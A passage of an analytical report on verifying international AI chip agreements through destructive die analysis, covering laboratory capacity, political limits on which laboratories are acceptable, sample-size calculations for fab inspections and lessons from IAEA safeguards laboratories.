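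They warn that some of their measurements come from a handful of cuts and are approximate. One cut meant for logic in the graphics processor hit the adjacent memory instead. The team could not explain the pattern of transistors it found until a chemical measurement revealed the mistake. Such mistakes are easy to correct in process analysis because the laboratory can cut again, but they also show how little of a die a few cross-sections sample.

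The 18 months are therefore the time it took to build a laboratory for process analysis. Full-chip extraction would also require equipment to delayer and image whole dies, software to stitch and read the images, and people who had done it before. Nothing in the report suggests that STEEL has tried full-chip extraction.

The cross-sections provide a check on the imaging estimates for a large AI die, which assumed that only the lowest four of 13 layers needed the smallest pixels. The Kirin 9030 has 14 levels of wiring. The distance from one wire to the next is 32.5 to 44 nm in the lowest four, 80 to 148 nm in the next eight and more than 1,900 nm in the top two. The fine wiring is confined to four levels, which matches the assumption, though an AI chip may have a different stack. The narrowest wires are about 22 nm wide, so each would be about 11 pixels across with 2 nm pixels and five or six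 with 4 nm pixels.

### The established laboratory and its rival

In its first report, SemiAnalysis criticised TechInsights. STEEL Team and colleagues claim that TechInsights has had "virtually no credible competition for decades", has underinvested in equipment as a result, and is for sale. They also claim that SemiAnalysis has higher revenue, but give no figures for either company. These claims come from a rival that also uses the report to invite readers to commission teardowns.

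The claim about competition is partly right, but "decades" is an exaggeration. TechInsights had a serious competitor until June 2016, when it merged with Chipworks. Sharecast's *Oakley Capital completes acquisition of TechInsights majority stake* describes Chipworks as TechInsights' main competitor at the time. The merger left one dominant company.

Whether TechInsights has underinvested is harder to judge. The company announced in *New Lab Investments Bringing us to the Future of Reverse Engineering* that it would buy three instruments in 2022: a new TEM, an ion beam etcher for delayering, and a CHIPSCANNER, an electron microscope from the German manufacturer Raith. It expected the CHIPSCANNER to improve its imaging of 3 nm chips, and said its existing TEM was starting to "age out" of cutting-edge work.

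TechInsights' *Investments*, the company's current account of its spending, says the laboratory is preparing for 2 nm chips and has verified TSMC's 3 nm process in an iPhone processor, so its equipment has evidently kept up with process analysis at recent nodes. But the only instruments the page names are the TEM and the CHIPSCANNER from the 2022 announcement. If those are still the company's latest large purchases, that supports SemiAnalysis's claim. The page may also be out of date, and TechInsights publishes no spending totals that would show whether it has made large purchases since.

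Tom's Hardware noted in its coverage of the STEEL report that nobody had officially confirmed the sale of TechInsights, and no announcement appears to have followed. Oakley Capital, a private equity firm, bought a majority stake in TechInsights in 2017. In December 2021 it agreed to move the company from one of its funds to another, with CVC Growth Funds as a co-investor (CVC's *Oakley agrees sale of TechInsights and follow on investment* (2021)). Cutler's *Oakley Capital Investments NAV increases in year to March* lists TechInsights among the largest contributors to the returns of Oakley's listed investment company in the first quarter of 2026, so Oakley presumably still held it then.

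Ownership matters to a verification agency because a new owner could change which customers the laboratory serves and what work it accepts. Oakley Capital, a current owner, says that TechInsights moved from one-off projects to subscriptions under Oakley's ownership, and that 65% of revenue is now recurring. Inspection work would be one-off and confidential, and would compete with the subscription reports for staff and instruments.

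The company is also small compared with the job. Sharecast put its 2016 revenue, including Chipworks, at $45 million. At the rental rate, single-beam SEM time for one large AI die would cost €74 million. The company's revenue has probably grown since 2016, but no business of this size could do such work with ordinary microscopes.

### Organisations with published results

At least two German groups have published relevant work. Besides the Bochum team, a project called RESEC, funded by the German research ministry, brought together a useful mix of partners: the chipmaker Infineon, the microscope maker Raith, the Technical University of Munich and a Fraunhofer research institute. Lippmann, Bette and colleagues (2022), in *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions*, describe the project's goal as a complete reverse-engineering process for chips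 at 40 nm and below. They were reporting at an interim stage, and tested the work on a design with experimental Trojans.

The table lists each organisation or team by the most advanced node in its published work.

| Organisation | Location | Type | Most advanced node | Depth of analysis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | Canada, Poland | Commercial | 3 nm | Process analysis; also sells circuit extraction, without stating a node | TechInsights |
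| University of Connecticut | US | University | 5 nm | Package removal and a cross-section | Mohammadi Anaei and colleagues |
| SemiAnalysis (STEEL) | US | Commercial | 7 nm class | Die photographs and cross-sections | STEEL Team and colleagues |
| Yole Group | France | Commercial | 7 nm class | Teardown, with the process partly assumed | Yole Group |
| Paul Scherrer Institute | Switzerland | Public research | 7 nm | X-ray image of a region a few micrometres across | Physics Today |
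| Varioscale and L3Harris | US | Equipment developer and defence contractor | 10 nm | Delayering across a whole chip, without a published netlist | DiBattista and colleagues |
| Ruhr University Bochum and partners | Germany | University and public research | 28 nm | One layer of a whole chip, compared with its design file | Puschner and colleagues |
| RESEC partners | Germany | Industry, university and public research | 40 nm and below (goal) | Complete reverse engineering, unfinished in 2022 | Lippmann and colleagues |
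| University of Florida | US | University | 130 nm | One layer of a whole chip | Asadi |

Six of these nine have worked on chips at 10 nm or below, but five of the six only examined small parts of the circuit or photographed the die. Only Varioscale and L3Harris have published evidence of physical work across a whole chip at 10 nm or below, and none of the nine has published a finished full-chip extraction at those nodes.

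TechInsights is the company most likely to have done one privately. It sells circuit extraction, has an ion beam etcher for delayering, and bought the CHIPSCANNER intending to use it on 3 nm chips. Its customers would have little reason to let it publish the result. The US intelligence programme behind the 10 nm work may also have gone further than its researchers could report.

Nine is therefore a minimum. The table omits Singaporean universities, Chinese firms and institutes, and most government laboratories. In the US, the Air Force Research Laboratory has sponsored the delayering of a chip with 24 layers to expose, though it was made at 45 nm, far from the leading edge. China must have capable laboratories, since SMIC could hardly have developed N+3 without cutting up its own test chips. For large AI dies, the number that matters is how many laboratories can process a whole chip at a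 recent node, and there is little public evidence of this for any country.

### Chipmakers' own laboratories

The chip industry itself probably has the most equipment and skill. Every advanced fab needs to find out why some of its chips fail, so it has electron microscopes, ion beams and people who know how to use them. GlobalFoundries, the US chipmaker, has more than 250 engineers and technicians in analytical laboratories in the US, Singapore and Germany, according to its *Analyzing Chips at the Atomic Level*. Julie Lee, who directs the laboratories at its headquarters in Malta, New York, compares them to a crime-scene unit because they collect physical evidence from chips during manufacturing and recommend improvements to the fab.

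Unlike outsiders, these laboratories know the materials and thickness of every layer, so they don't have to sacrifice dies to work out a removal recipe. They also have the final version of the layout.

Failure analysts usually examine only a small area of a chip, after an electrical test has shown roughly where the fault is. Equipment makers design their products for this work. Tescan's *Semiconductor Failure Analysis with Device Integrity* advertises an instrument that combines an SEM with a xenon ion beam and can expose features at 7 nm and below. That is encouraging for a laboratory that wants to buy proven delayering equipment, but Tescan doesn't say how large an area its customers can expose, and "large-area" in failure analysis may mean a small fraction of an 800 mm² die.

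The bigger problem is finding an independent laboratory. A fab's own laboratory cannot certify that the fab has kept to an agreement, and a competitor's laboratory would learn trade secrets from the dies. Most chipmakers also need their instruments for production, where a delay in finding a fault can spoil wafers worth far more than an inspection contract.

Inspectors might still use a fab's laboratory for part of the work. The fab's technicians could thin and delayer a die with their own recipe while inspectors watched, and the inspectors could then image it on a microscope they controlled. This would save months of preparation. It would also give the fab a chance to damage areas it wanted to hide, so inspectors would have to check some dies entirely by themselves. A count of independent capacity should exclude chipmakers' laboratories, but a new laboratory would try to hire their staff.

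### What limits growth

Money for instruments is probably not the tightest limit. Makers usually quote prices to each customer, and neither TechInsights nor Tescan gives any for the instruments described above. The available figures for microscopes are rough. Principe and colleagues put a multi-beam SEM in the seven figures, and Becker, of the Bochum team, spoke of several million dollars for a microscope better suited to chips. Suppose that a multi-beam SEM costs $5 million, lasts five years and works 300 days a year. At 22 tool-days for a large AI die:

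300 ÷ 22 ≈ 13.6 dies a year

$5 million ÷ (5 × 13.6) ≈ $73,000 per die

The price and lifetime are assumptions, and maintenance would add to the cost. But even at twice the assumed price, buying the machine would cost about $150,000 per die, far less than renting single-beam microscopes. A laboratory that planned to analyse many large dies would have to buy the faster machine.

At the older ion-beam rate, one multi-beam SEM could keep four or five delayering machines busy. Without published rates for newer equipment, a laboratory would have to test one delayering machine before it knew how many to order.

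STEEL must have ordered, received and installed its instruments in less than 18 months, because it also analysed chips for paying customers within that period. A multi-beam SEM may take longer to deliver, since it is more specialised than a TEM or an ordinary SEM. If several governments ordered multi-beam SEMs at once, delivery times would also depend on the manufacturer's production capacity, which none of the companies involved publishes.

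The supply of trained staff is likely to be a bigger constraint. Ottawa Business Journal reported that TechInsights had about 200 employees in the Ottawa area and 200 elsewhere when it bought the market research firm VLSI. Those numbers include salespeople and market analysts, so the laboratory staff was smaller. TechInsights claims more than 1,000 years of combined experience for its engineering team, which would mean about a hundred engineers if they averaged ten years each. GlobalFoundries has more people in its analytical laboratories than TechInsights had in the Ottawa area.

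The skill is also concentrated in a few places. TechInsights grew out of work at the Ottawa company MOSAID in the 1980s, and its former rival Chipworks was in the same city. SemiAnalysis chose Hillsboro, where Intel develops its manufacturing processes, and the experienced people nearby may be one reason it could start so quickly. A second or third new laboratory would have more trouble hiring the same people.

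An existing laboratory can get more from its instruments by adding shifts. In 2020 TechInsights ran its laboratories in Ottawa and Warsaw on three shifts, seven days a week, as part of its plan to keep operating during the pandemic. A week has 168 hours, so a post that needs an operator at all times requires more than four people working 40 hours each, or five to allow for holidays and illness. This staffing is needed mainly for delayering, since microscopes can run unattended overnight.

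Reviewing the results could require as many people as running the machines. At the Bochum software's original error rate and ten seconds per false alarm, checking one layer of 13.6 large dies a year would take about 11,300 hours, or six full-time analysts. At a minute per alarm, it would take nearly 40 analysts. The newer software would reduce the six analysts to two if it performed as well on large chips at recent nodes as it did on a small one at 28 nm. These analysts need less training than the technicians who delayer chips, and software may eventually do most of their work.

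Clean rooms and computing seem easier to provide. The laboratory has to keep dust off a die for weeks while it alternates between delayering and imaging, but it handles only a few dies at a time, so its clean room can be smaller than a fab's. One multi-beam SEM working all year on large AI dies would produce about 18 petabytes of images, an amount that datacenter operators routinely store. A verification laboratory would probably have to keep the images on its own premises, since they reveal the complete layout of a confidential product.

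### How politics reduces the supply

Some laboratories could do the work but would be unacceptable to one side of an agreement or legally barred from helping. On 9 October 2025, China put TechInsights and 13 other foreign organisations on its "unreliable entity list". Most of them are based in the US and work in the defence and intelligence sectors, according to Ji and Ma in the *South China Morning Post*.

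The official notice bans the listed organisations from importing from or exporting to China and from making new investments there. It also bans organisations and individuals in China from doing business or cooperating with them, and in particular from providing them with data or sensitive information. CISTEC's *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025), an analysis by a Japanese trade-control body, notes that earlier listings had mainly used the trade and investment bans. The notice, which Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre reprinted in its weekly bulletin, names ten TechInsights companies, including those in Poland, Japan, South Korea and the US. TechInsights therefore cannot avoid the bans by sending Chinese work to its Warsaw laboratory.

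China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused the listed organisations of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. It did not say which accusation applied to TechInsights, but news reports pointed to the company's work on Huawei. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) credits TechInsights with a central role in revealing Huawei's secrets since 2023. Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* reports that it also helped to show that TSMC had made Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip despite US sanctions. Identifying who made a chip is close to what a verification laboratory would do.

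The listing has not stopped TechInsights from analysing Chinese chips. It was able to publish its first report on the Kirin 9030 two months after the notice because it needed only a purchased phone. In a fab inspection, however, inspectors would take dies from the fab itself, and the fab or its customer would have to hand over the layout for a design-file comparison. The ban on sending data and sensitive information covers this, so a Chinese fab that cooperated with TechInsights would break Chinese law unless the government made an exception.

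Governments can make such exceptions quickly when they want to. After trade talks with the US in Kuala Lumpur, China lifted or suspended the measures in three earlier notices, effective 10 November 2025. It also noted that Chinese companies could apply for permission to deal with listed organisations. The Shenzhen bulletin of 10 November 2025 shows that the October notice was not among the three, and Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) gives no revocation date for it. An agreement on AI chips could include removing TechInsights from the list, but the laboratory's access to Chinese samples would then depend on relations between governments.

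Other laboratories in the table would face objections even without a formal ban. China would be unlikely to give its most advanced dies to L3Harris, a US defence contractor, or accept findings from equipment that Varioscale developed with help from a US intelligence programme. STEEL is not on the October list, but it is a US company that publishes detailed reports on Huawei and SMIC. The US would similarly object to sending the designs of its leading AI chips to a laboratory in China. The German and Swiss groups might be acceptable to both sides, but so far they have published only work on a single layer at 28 nm or X-ray images of a few micrometres.

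For a Chinese AI chip at a 7 nm node, the laboratories with the strongest evidence of ability are those China has most reason to refuse. The parties could build a joint laboratory, but it would take at least as long as STEEL and would have to attempt harder work. Alternatively, each side could have every die type analysed by a laboratory it trusts. Two laboratories working in parallel would take no longer than one, but each inspection would need twice the tool-days and analysts, and at least twice the dies.

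## How many dies inspectors would need to examine

Inspectors could not take apart every AI die that a fab makes, because the analysis destroys the die. They would have to examine a random sample and judge the rest by it. The sample size depends on how small a violation they want to catch and how sure they want to be of catching it.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose that a fab makes *N* dies in a year and that *M* of them break the rules. A die picked at random complies with probability 1 − *M*/*N*. If inspectors pick *n* dies independently, the chance that all of them comply is (1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ, and in that case the inspection finds nothing. The detection probability *p* is the chance of finding at least one bad die:

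*p* = 1 − (1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ

Solving for *n* gives the sample size:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

If 1% of the dies break the rules and inspectors want a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, they need to examine 230 dies (ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.99) = 229.1, rounded up).

| Share of dies that break the rules | Sample for 50% detection | Sample for 90% | Sample for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 |
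| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 23,025 | 29,956 |

When the share of dies in violation is small, the number inspectors would need to examine is about 2.3 divided by that share for a 90% chance of detection, or 3 divided by it for 95%. Catching a violation one tenth the size therefore takes ten times as many dies, while raising the chance of detection from 90% to 95% takes only about 30% more.

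The fab's total output affects the number of dies inspectors need to examine only by changing the share that are in violation. Finding a 1% violation takes 230 dies whether the fab makes 100,000 a year or 10 million. For small batches, the formula slightly overstates the number needed, because inspectors would not examine the same die twice. In a batch of 1,000 dies with ten bad ones, about 205 would be enough.

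If inspectors examine 230 dies and find no violations, they can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of the dies break the rules. They cannot conclude that none do, because a fab with violations in 0.1% of its dies would pass that inspection 79% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the laboratory recognises every bad die it examines. If it recognises only a fraction *d* of them, the share has to be multiplied by *d*:

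*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *d* × *M*/*N*)

The Bochum team found seven of the ten changes on its 28 nm chip. If each bad die differed from its design file by one change of that kind, *d* would be about 0.7, and the sample needed to detect a 1% violation would rise from 230 dies to 328. At *d* = 0.5, it would be 460.

This correction works only if the misses are random, such as those caused by dust. If a fab swapped two of the 28 nm cells that look identical from the back, *d* would be zero, and no sample would be large enough to detect the swap unless the laboratory changed its method.

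Larger samples also produce more false positives. If a laboratory wrongly flagged one compliant die in 1,000, a sample of 2,302 would produce about two false positives. Inspectors would need to examine another die from the same wafer to check each positive result before accusing anyone.

### Two estimates for chips in data centres

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, used almost the same formula to estimate how many AI chips inspectors would have to examine each year. Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, and that the world had 2.5 billion chips that could contribute to one. The illicit chips would then make up 0.0004% to 0.004% of the total. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year.

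For comparison, Baker estimated that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, examines about 140,000 items a year. This assumes that it takes inventory at 80% of about 700 facilities and examines 250 items at each. The chip inspections would involve between 0.4 and about 4 times as many items. Baker describes the figures as "just back-of-the-envelope calculations".

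Baker deliberately set the 2.5 billion far above actual production. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s in January 2026. Baker's assumed stock is more than 160 times that number. Baker also notes that doubling the number of chips doubles the sample inspectors need, because the same number of illicit chips becomes half as large a share of the total.

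Baker had in mind inspectors who visit a data centre or storage site, ask for randomly chosen chips by serial number and check them for tampering. The cost estimate assumes that each examination takes 100 chips out of service for one day, after which they go back to work. None of these chips would go to a laboratory for delayering, so the range of 58,000 to 580,000 is not the number of dies that laboratories would have to take apart.

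Baker's formula is a variant of one in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes a way to detect forbidden training of large AI models. Each chip would save a record of its memory at random times, about once every ten days. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips each month, looking for at least one record from a forbidden training run.

In Shavit's formula, *M*/*N* is the share of chips that a forbidden run would need, and *d* is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one record during the month. If a chip saves one record every ten days on average, *d* is about 95%.

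Shavit considered a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10²⁵ operations. Completing that run in 30 days would take about 1,300 chips. Inspectors would need to examine about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year, for a 90% chance of detecting the run. Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about 232 inspectors. By comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

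An inspector who checks a thousand chips a year has about two hours for each. That is enough time to confirm a serial number, read the stored records and look for physical damage, but not to take the chip apart. Shavit recognises that someone could build a chip with untrustworthy records from the start, but considers a complete defence against such attacks beyond the paper's scope. Destructive analysis of dies from the fab would address part of that problem.

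### Proposals for inspecting fabs

Proposals that deal with fabs more directly tend not to give a sample size. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest that experts from each country review a chip's design and then confirm that "a small number of randomly selected fabricated chips" match it. They don't specify the number, but they say the parties might need many such tests while a chip is in development. Their separate proposal for monitoring fabs relies on inventory audits, cameras and interviews with employees.

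Examining a few dies could be enough. Inspectors are worried about a hidden way around the agreement's controls in the chip's design, and every die made from that design would contain it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the full text of a draft treaty. MIRI is a US organisation that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. Article VI would have an international body monitor chip production from fabrication through packaging and assembly. It gives no sample size and leaves the methods to an annex that has not been written.

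The same article would halt AI chip production at any facility where monitoring was not feasible. If the annex made destructive analysis a condition of production, a shortage of laboratories could shut down a fab that had done nothing wrong.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors examine a sample of chips, possibly midway through production, to check that they contain any required control mechanisms. They do not give a sample size. Inspectors could also estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines.

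*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of fabs and data centres as ready to use now. But it cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues that places destructive testing of hardware samples at the highest level of assurance, which they consider not yet feasible. The difference is reasonable because walking through a fab and counting machines takes far less preparation than taking its chips apart.

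### How many AI dies fabs make

No sample size for fabs has been published, so the best option is to apply the formula to current output. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates the number of leading-edge wafers by dividing the foundry TSMC's revenue at each node by a typical wafer price (about $20,000 at 3 nm and $17,500 at 5 nm), then scaling up the result to include other manufacturers. This gives a worldwide output in 2025 of about 1.42 million wafers at 3 nm and 2.41 million at 5 nm, or 3.8 million in total. SemiAnalysis's figures for TSMC's 3 nm output are somewhat lower in every quarter, so an error of around 10% would not be surprising.

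Most of these wafers hold phone and computer processors. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 10% of TSMC's capacity at these nodes, or about 345,000 wafers. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 62 dies of 800 mm². Epoch AI puts the share that work at 50 to 85% for advanced nodes. At 70%:

345,000 wafers × 62 dies × 70% ≈ 15 million working dies

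Sales figures provide a check on this number. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, compiled from financial reports and company disclosures, listed about 7.7 million AI chips sold in the first three quarters of 2025. That suggests about 10 million for the whole year.

These are packaged chips, and many contain more than one die. Nvidia's B200 and B300, which made up more than a quarter of the total, each have two large dies. The total was therefore well above 10 million dies, and 15 million is a reasonable round figure. Some AI dies are much smaller than 800 mm², which would make the true count higher. The wafer estimate also leaves out Huawei, which Epoch AI estimates sells about 200,000 AI chips a quarter.

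Output is growing quickly. Worldwide production at 3 and 5 nm ran at an annual rate of 4.3 million wafers in the last quarter of 2025. The capacity of TSMC's CoWoS process, which joins AI dies to their memory, is a better guide to the number of AI dies. Analysts cited by Epoch AI expect it to rise from about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to about 100,000 at the end of 2026. If growth is steady, average capacity will be nearly 60% higher in 2026 than in 2025. If the number of AI dies grows at the same rate, it will reach about 24 million in 2026.

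### Sample sizes for current output

The table applies the formula to both years, assuming that the laboratory recognises every bad die. Samples above 1,000 are rounded.

| Dies that break the rules | 2025: 90% detection | 2025: 95% | 2026: 90% | 2026: 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of output | 230 | 299 | 230 | 299 |
| 100,000 | 345 | 448 | 552 | 718 |
| 10,000 | 3,450 | 4,490 | 5,530 | 7,190 |
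| 1,000 | 34,500 | 44,900 | 55,300 | 71,900 |

At 2025 output, Baker's range of 10,000 to 100,000 illicit chips would require 345 to 3,450 samples. This is less than a hundredth of Baker's result, entirely because Baker uses a larger chip population. Even 345 is far more than the roughly 14 large dies one multi-beam SEM could image in a year.

How large a violation must be to matter is both a political and a technical choice. At the speed Shavit assumes, 10,000 H100s running perfectly for a year could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit 300 times lower. It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility.

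To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of 16 bad dies among 15 million, inspectors would have to destroy about 2 million, or 13% of the year's output. Random sampling is impractical for detecting violations that small. An agreement as strict as the MIRI draft would have to track every chip and use destructive analysis only to confirm that each product was what its maker claimed.

### One die per wafer

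The formula assumes that dies are drawn independently, but dies from the same wafer are nearly always alike. A fab prints each layer by repeating one mask pattern across the wafer, and a large AI die leaves no room on the mask for a second design. If one die on a wafer has an undeclared block of circuitry, the others almost certainly have it too.

Inspectors should therefore take one die from each of many wafers. In the example with a 1% violation, 230 dies from 230 wafers would give a 90% chance of detection. Taking 230 dies from four wafers would reduce that chance to about 4%, hardly better than examining four dies.

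Sampling by wafer would require inspectors to examine at most 345,000 dies, one from each wafer, to cover all of 2025's output. That is still more than any laboratory could examine. This method can also miss changes made after printing. Manufacturers can blow tiny fuses on individual dies to switch features on or off, so two dies from the same wafer may leave the fab with different settings.

The sample could be much smaller if inspectors controlled the masks. A fab that wanted to put a forbidden design on 1% of its wafers would need at least one extra mask and have to load it for those wafers. If inspectors could seal the approved masks and confirm that the fab used no others, every die of a product would be the same, so *M*/*N* would be either zero or one and a single successful analysis would show which. To allow for dust and spoiled dies, inspectors might take two to five samples of each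 product instead of hundreds.

Nobody has shown that inspectors could control masks this closely. They would need constant access to the most secret part of the fab, and the operator might prefer to give up a few hundred dies instead.

### Separate samples for each fab and product

A single worldwide sample would be poor at detecting a violation concentrated in one place. Suppose one product accounts for 5% of all AI dies and 1% of its dies break the rules. The bad dies are only 0.05% of the total, so a worldwide sample of 230 would have an 11% chance of including at least one. Inspectors would need to examine 230 dies of that product alone to have a 90% chance of finding at least one.

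Inspectors would need a separate sample for each product and fab. Epoch AI's sales table lists 13 AI chip models for the third quarter of 2025, though some of them share a die design. Sampling 230 dies of each model would take 2,990 dies. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants make chips on the TSMC process used for most AI chips. If three plants each made all 13 models, inspectors would need 8,970 dies to get the same assurance for every combination of model and plant.

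Conversely, a government could spread a violation over several companies. Shavit points out that each company's share could then be too small to notice, and suggests that an international inspectorate treat the companies as one large owner. Fab inspectors could likewise combine the results from all the fabs in a country. They would still need separate samples for any product they considered especially sensitive.

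The number of dies also depends on how quickly inspectors need to detect a violation. A sample of 230 spread over a year might not catch a violation until most of the illicit dies had left the fab. For a 90% chance of catching a 1% violation within the month it happened, inspectors would need to examine 230 dies every month, or 2,760 a year. But if the violation continued for several years, examining only 69 dies a year would give them a 50% chance of catching it in any one year and an 88% chance over three. That might be enough to deter a government that feared being caught at all.

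### Choosing the dies

Inspectors have to pick the dies themselves, because a fab that chose for them would hand over compliant ones. They also have to keep the samples under seal on the way to the laboratory, as nuclear inspectors do.

Making 3,450 dies would cost about $1.6 million, or about $460 each, assuming $20,000 per wafer and 43 working dies on each wafer. Buying 3,450 finished B300s instead would cost about $148 million at Epoch AI's figure of $43,000 per chip, and the laboratory would also have to remove the package and the memory.

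Dies that failed the fab's electrical tests would be cheaper still, since destroying them would cost the fab almost nothing. The fab printed them with the same masks as the working dies on the wafer, so they would show the same undeclared circuitry. At a yield of 70%, about 30% of the dies on each wafer would be available. Inspectors would have to distinguish the defects that caused the failures from deliberate changes, which they could do by checking the same spot on another die from the wafer.

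Taking samples midway through production, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, could also save laboratory work. If inspectors removed a wafer after the fab added the finest wiring but before it added the thicker layers above it, the laboratory would have less to strip away. But the fab would lose the whole wafer, and inspectors would still need finished dies to check the upper layers.

These samples all come from wafers the fab has declared to contain AI dies, but a fab could also make AI dies on wafers it had declared as phone processors. In 2025, 10,000 working dies would have taken up about 230 of the 3.8 million leading-edge wafers, and inspectors would have had to check about 38,000 wafers for a 90% chance of finding at least one of those 230. Most of these checks would need no laboratory, because anyone can see the difference between a wafer with 62 large dies and one with several hundred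 small ones.

If the fab hid the wafers altogether, no sample would include them. Baker suggests detecting hidden production with instruments on the chip-making machines, checks on the fab's purchases of materials and continuous monitoring of everything that leaves the site.

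## How nuclear safeguards laboratories handle inspection samples

After inspectors seal their dies, a laboratory must analyse them in a way that every party to the agreement will accept. The IAEA has done this with nuclear samples for decades. Its inspectors collect small samples at nuclear sites, and a limited group of approved laboratories analyses them.

In 2023 the IAEA collected 565 samples of nuclear material and 600 environmental samples. Together, these are less than 1% of the 140,000 items that Baker estimated the agency examines each year, so almost all the checking happens on site.

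Inspectors take nuclear material samples to check whether a state's accounts of its uranium and plutonium are correct. They also take environmental samples, which can reveal material or activities that the state did not declare. A die taken from a fab would be more like a nuclear material sample, because the laboratory would compare it with a declaration.

The IAEA's own laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, analyses nearly all the nuclear material samples. It can handle at most 20% of the environmental samples, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024). Laboratories in member states analyse the rest. This network has 26 qualified laboratories across 13 countries, including the US, China and Russia, and the European Commission, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency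 of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Seven of the laboratories are American, including the Savannah River National Laboratory, according to its web page *Network of Analytical Laboratories*.

### One swipe from the plant to the result

To take an environmental sample, inspectors collect packaged sampling kits before a trip and wipe a clean cloth over a surface at the site (Wagman, *Life cycle of a sample*). Work with uranium or plutonium releases tiny particles that settle on walls and equipment, and cleaning rarely removes them all. Inspectors usually take several swipes in each place and seal them in bags to keep out dust from elsewhere.

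Every swipe goes to Seibersdorf first, even if another laboratory will analyse it. Technicians there screen it by measuring its radiation, because opening a heavily contaminated swipe could endanger staff and contaminate a laboratory that searches for only a few particles.

Screening also helps the agency choose the type of analysis. In bulk analysis, technicians dissolve the whole swipe and measure its average composition. In particle analysis, they find individual particles and measure each one. A single particle of weapons-grade uranium among thousands of ordinary ones would barely change the average, but it would stand out in a particle analysis.

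The agency then gives the swipe a code that hides its origin and sends it out for analysis. According to Wagman, the agency distributes swipes among Seibersdorf and 16 other laboratories. Since a laboratory does not know which country a swipe came from, it cannot favour an ally or incriminate a rival. The code also lets the agency test laboratories without their knowledge, by including a cloth with known contents or by sending two swipes from the same place to different laboratories. If the laboratories' results disagree, the agency can analyse another swipe from that place before it questions the state.

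Seibersdorf has a large secondary ion mass spectrometer, which works on the same principle chip laboratories use to measure doping. The IAEA says the spectrometer can identify a particle one-hundredth the width of a human hair.

The laboratories report their measurements to the agency. Its analysts compare the measurements with the state's declarations and other evidence, so the laboratories never have to decide whether a state has broken the rules.

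The agency also checks the laboratories by regularly having them measure comparable material and comparing the results. It tracks the timeliness of each stage from collection to analysis. Some laboratories in the network, including SRNL, are qualified to supply reference materials, which have a known composition.

### Which steps add time

After renewing its laboratories in 2015, the IAEA reported that analysis time had fallen from 20 to 15 days for uranium and from 55 to 35 days for plutonium. These figures exclude shipping, waiting and the final evaluation.

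Most swipes go to Seibersdorf and then to a national laboratory, and may wait at both. Blind tests and duplicates also take up laboratory time that could go to new samples. The agency has good reason to accept these delays. A positive result could amount to accusing a government of a secret weapons programme, and that government's scientists would look for any sign of contamination or bias.

The IAEA measures samples on site when it can, to avoid shipping them. It jointly operates a laboratory at Rokkasho in Japan that analyses only nuclear material from that site. At enrichment plants, inspectors can measure uranium samples with a system called COMPUCEA. The agency says that not having to ship these samples helps it detect undeclared production in time.

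The IAEA also wants quick and reliable results for high-priority samples. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists this among the improvements that need outside support, but not among the 17 needs that the agency ranks highest.

### A shortage of laboratories

Balsley and colleagues, who work for the IAEA, report that the number of environmental samples doubled in a decade, from about 300 to 600 a year. By 2024, an average environmental sample took a month longer to process than in 2019, mainly because the national laboratories could not handle more samples.

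The increase may have been smaller, closer to 50%, because an IAEA fact sheet archived in 2015 gives an average of more than 400 swipe samples a year. The fact sheet also lists 18 partner laboratories in nine countries, so the network has since gained eight laboratories. But a laboratory in the network does not necessarily help with the shortage. As of March 2023, SRNL was qualified to analyse nuclear material and to support quality control, but not to analyse environmental samples.

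The load on each laboratory is surprisingly small. If Seibersdorf takes 120 of the 600 environmental samples and the 16 other laboratories share the rest equally, then:

480 ÷ 16 = 30 samples per laboratory per year

That is only about twice the 13.6 large AI dies that one multi-beam SEM could image in a year. The comparison is rough, since a sample may include several swipes and the laboratories have other customers, but it shows that a network can develop a backlog with only a few dozen difficult samples per laboratory.

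The agency responded by asking existing members for more capacity and looking for new ones, particularly for bulk analysis and uranium particles. Qualifying a new laboratory typically takes two to five years, so the agency prefers candidates that already have suitable equipment and experience.

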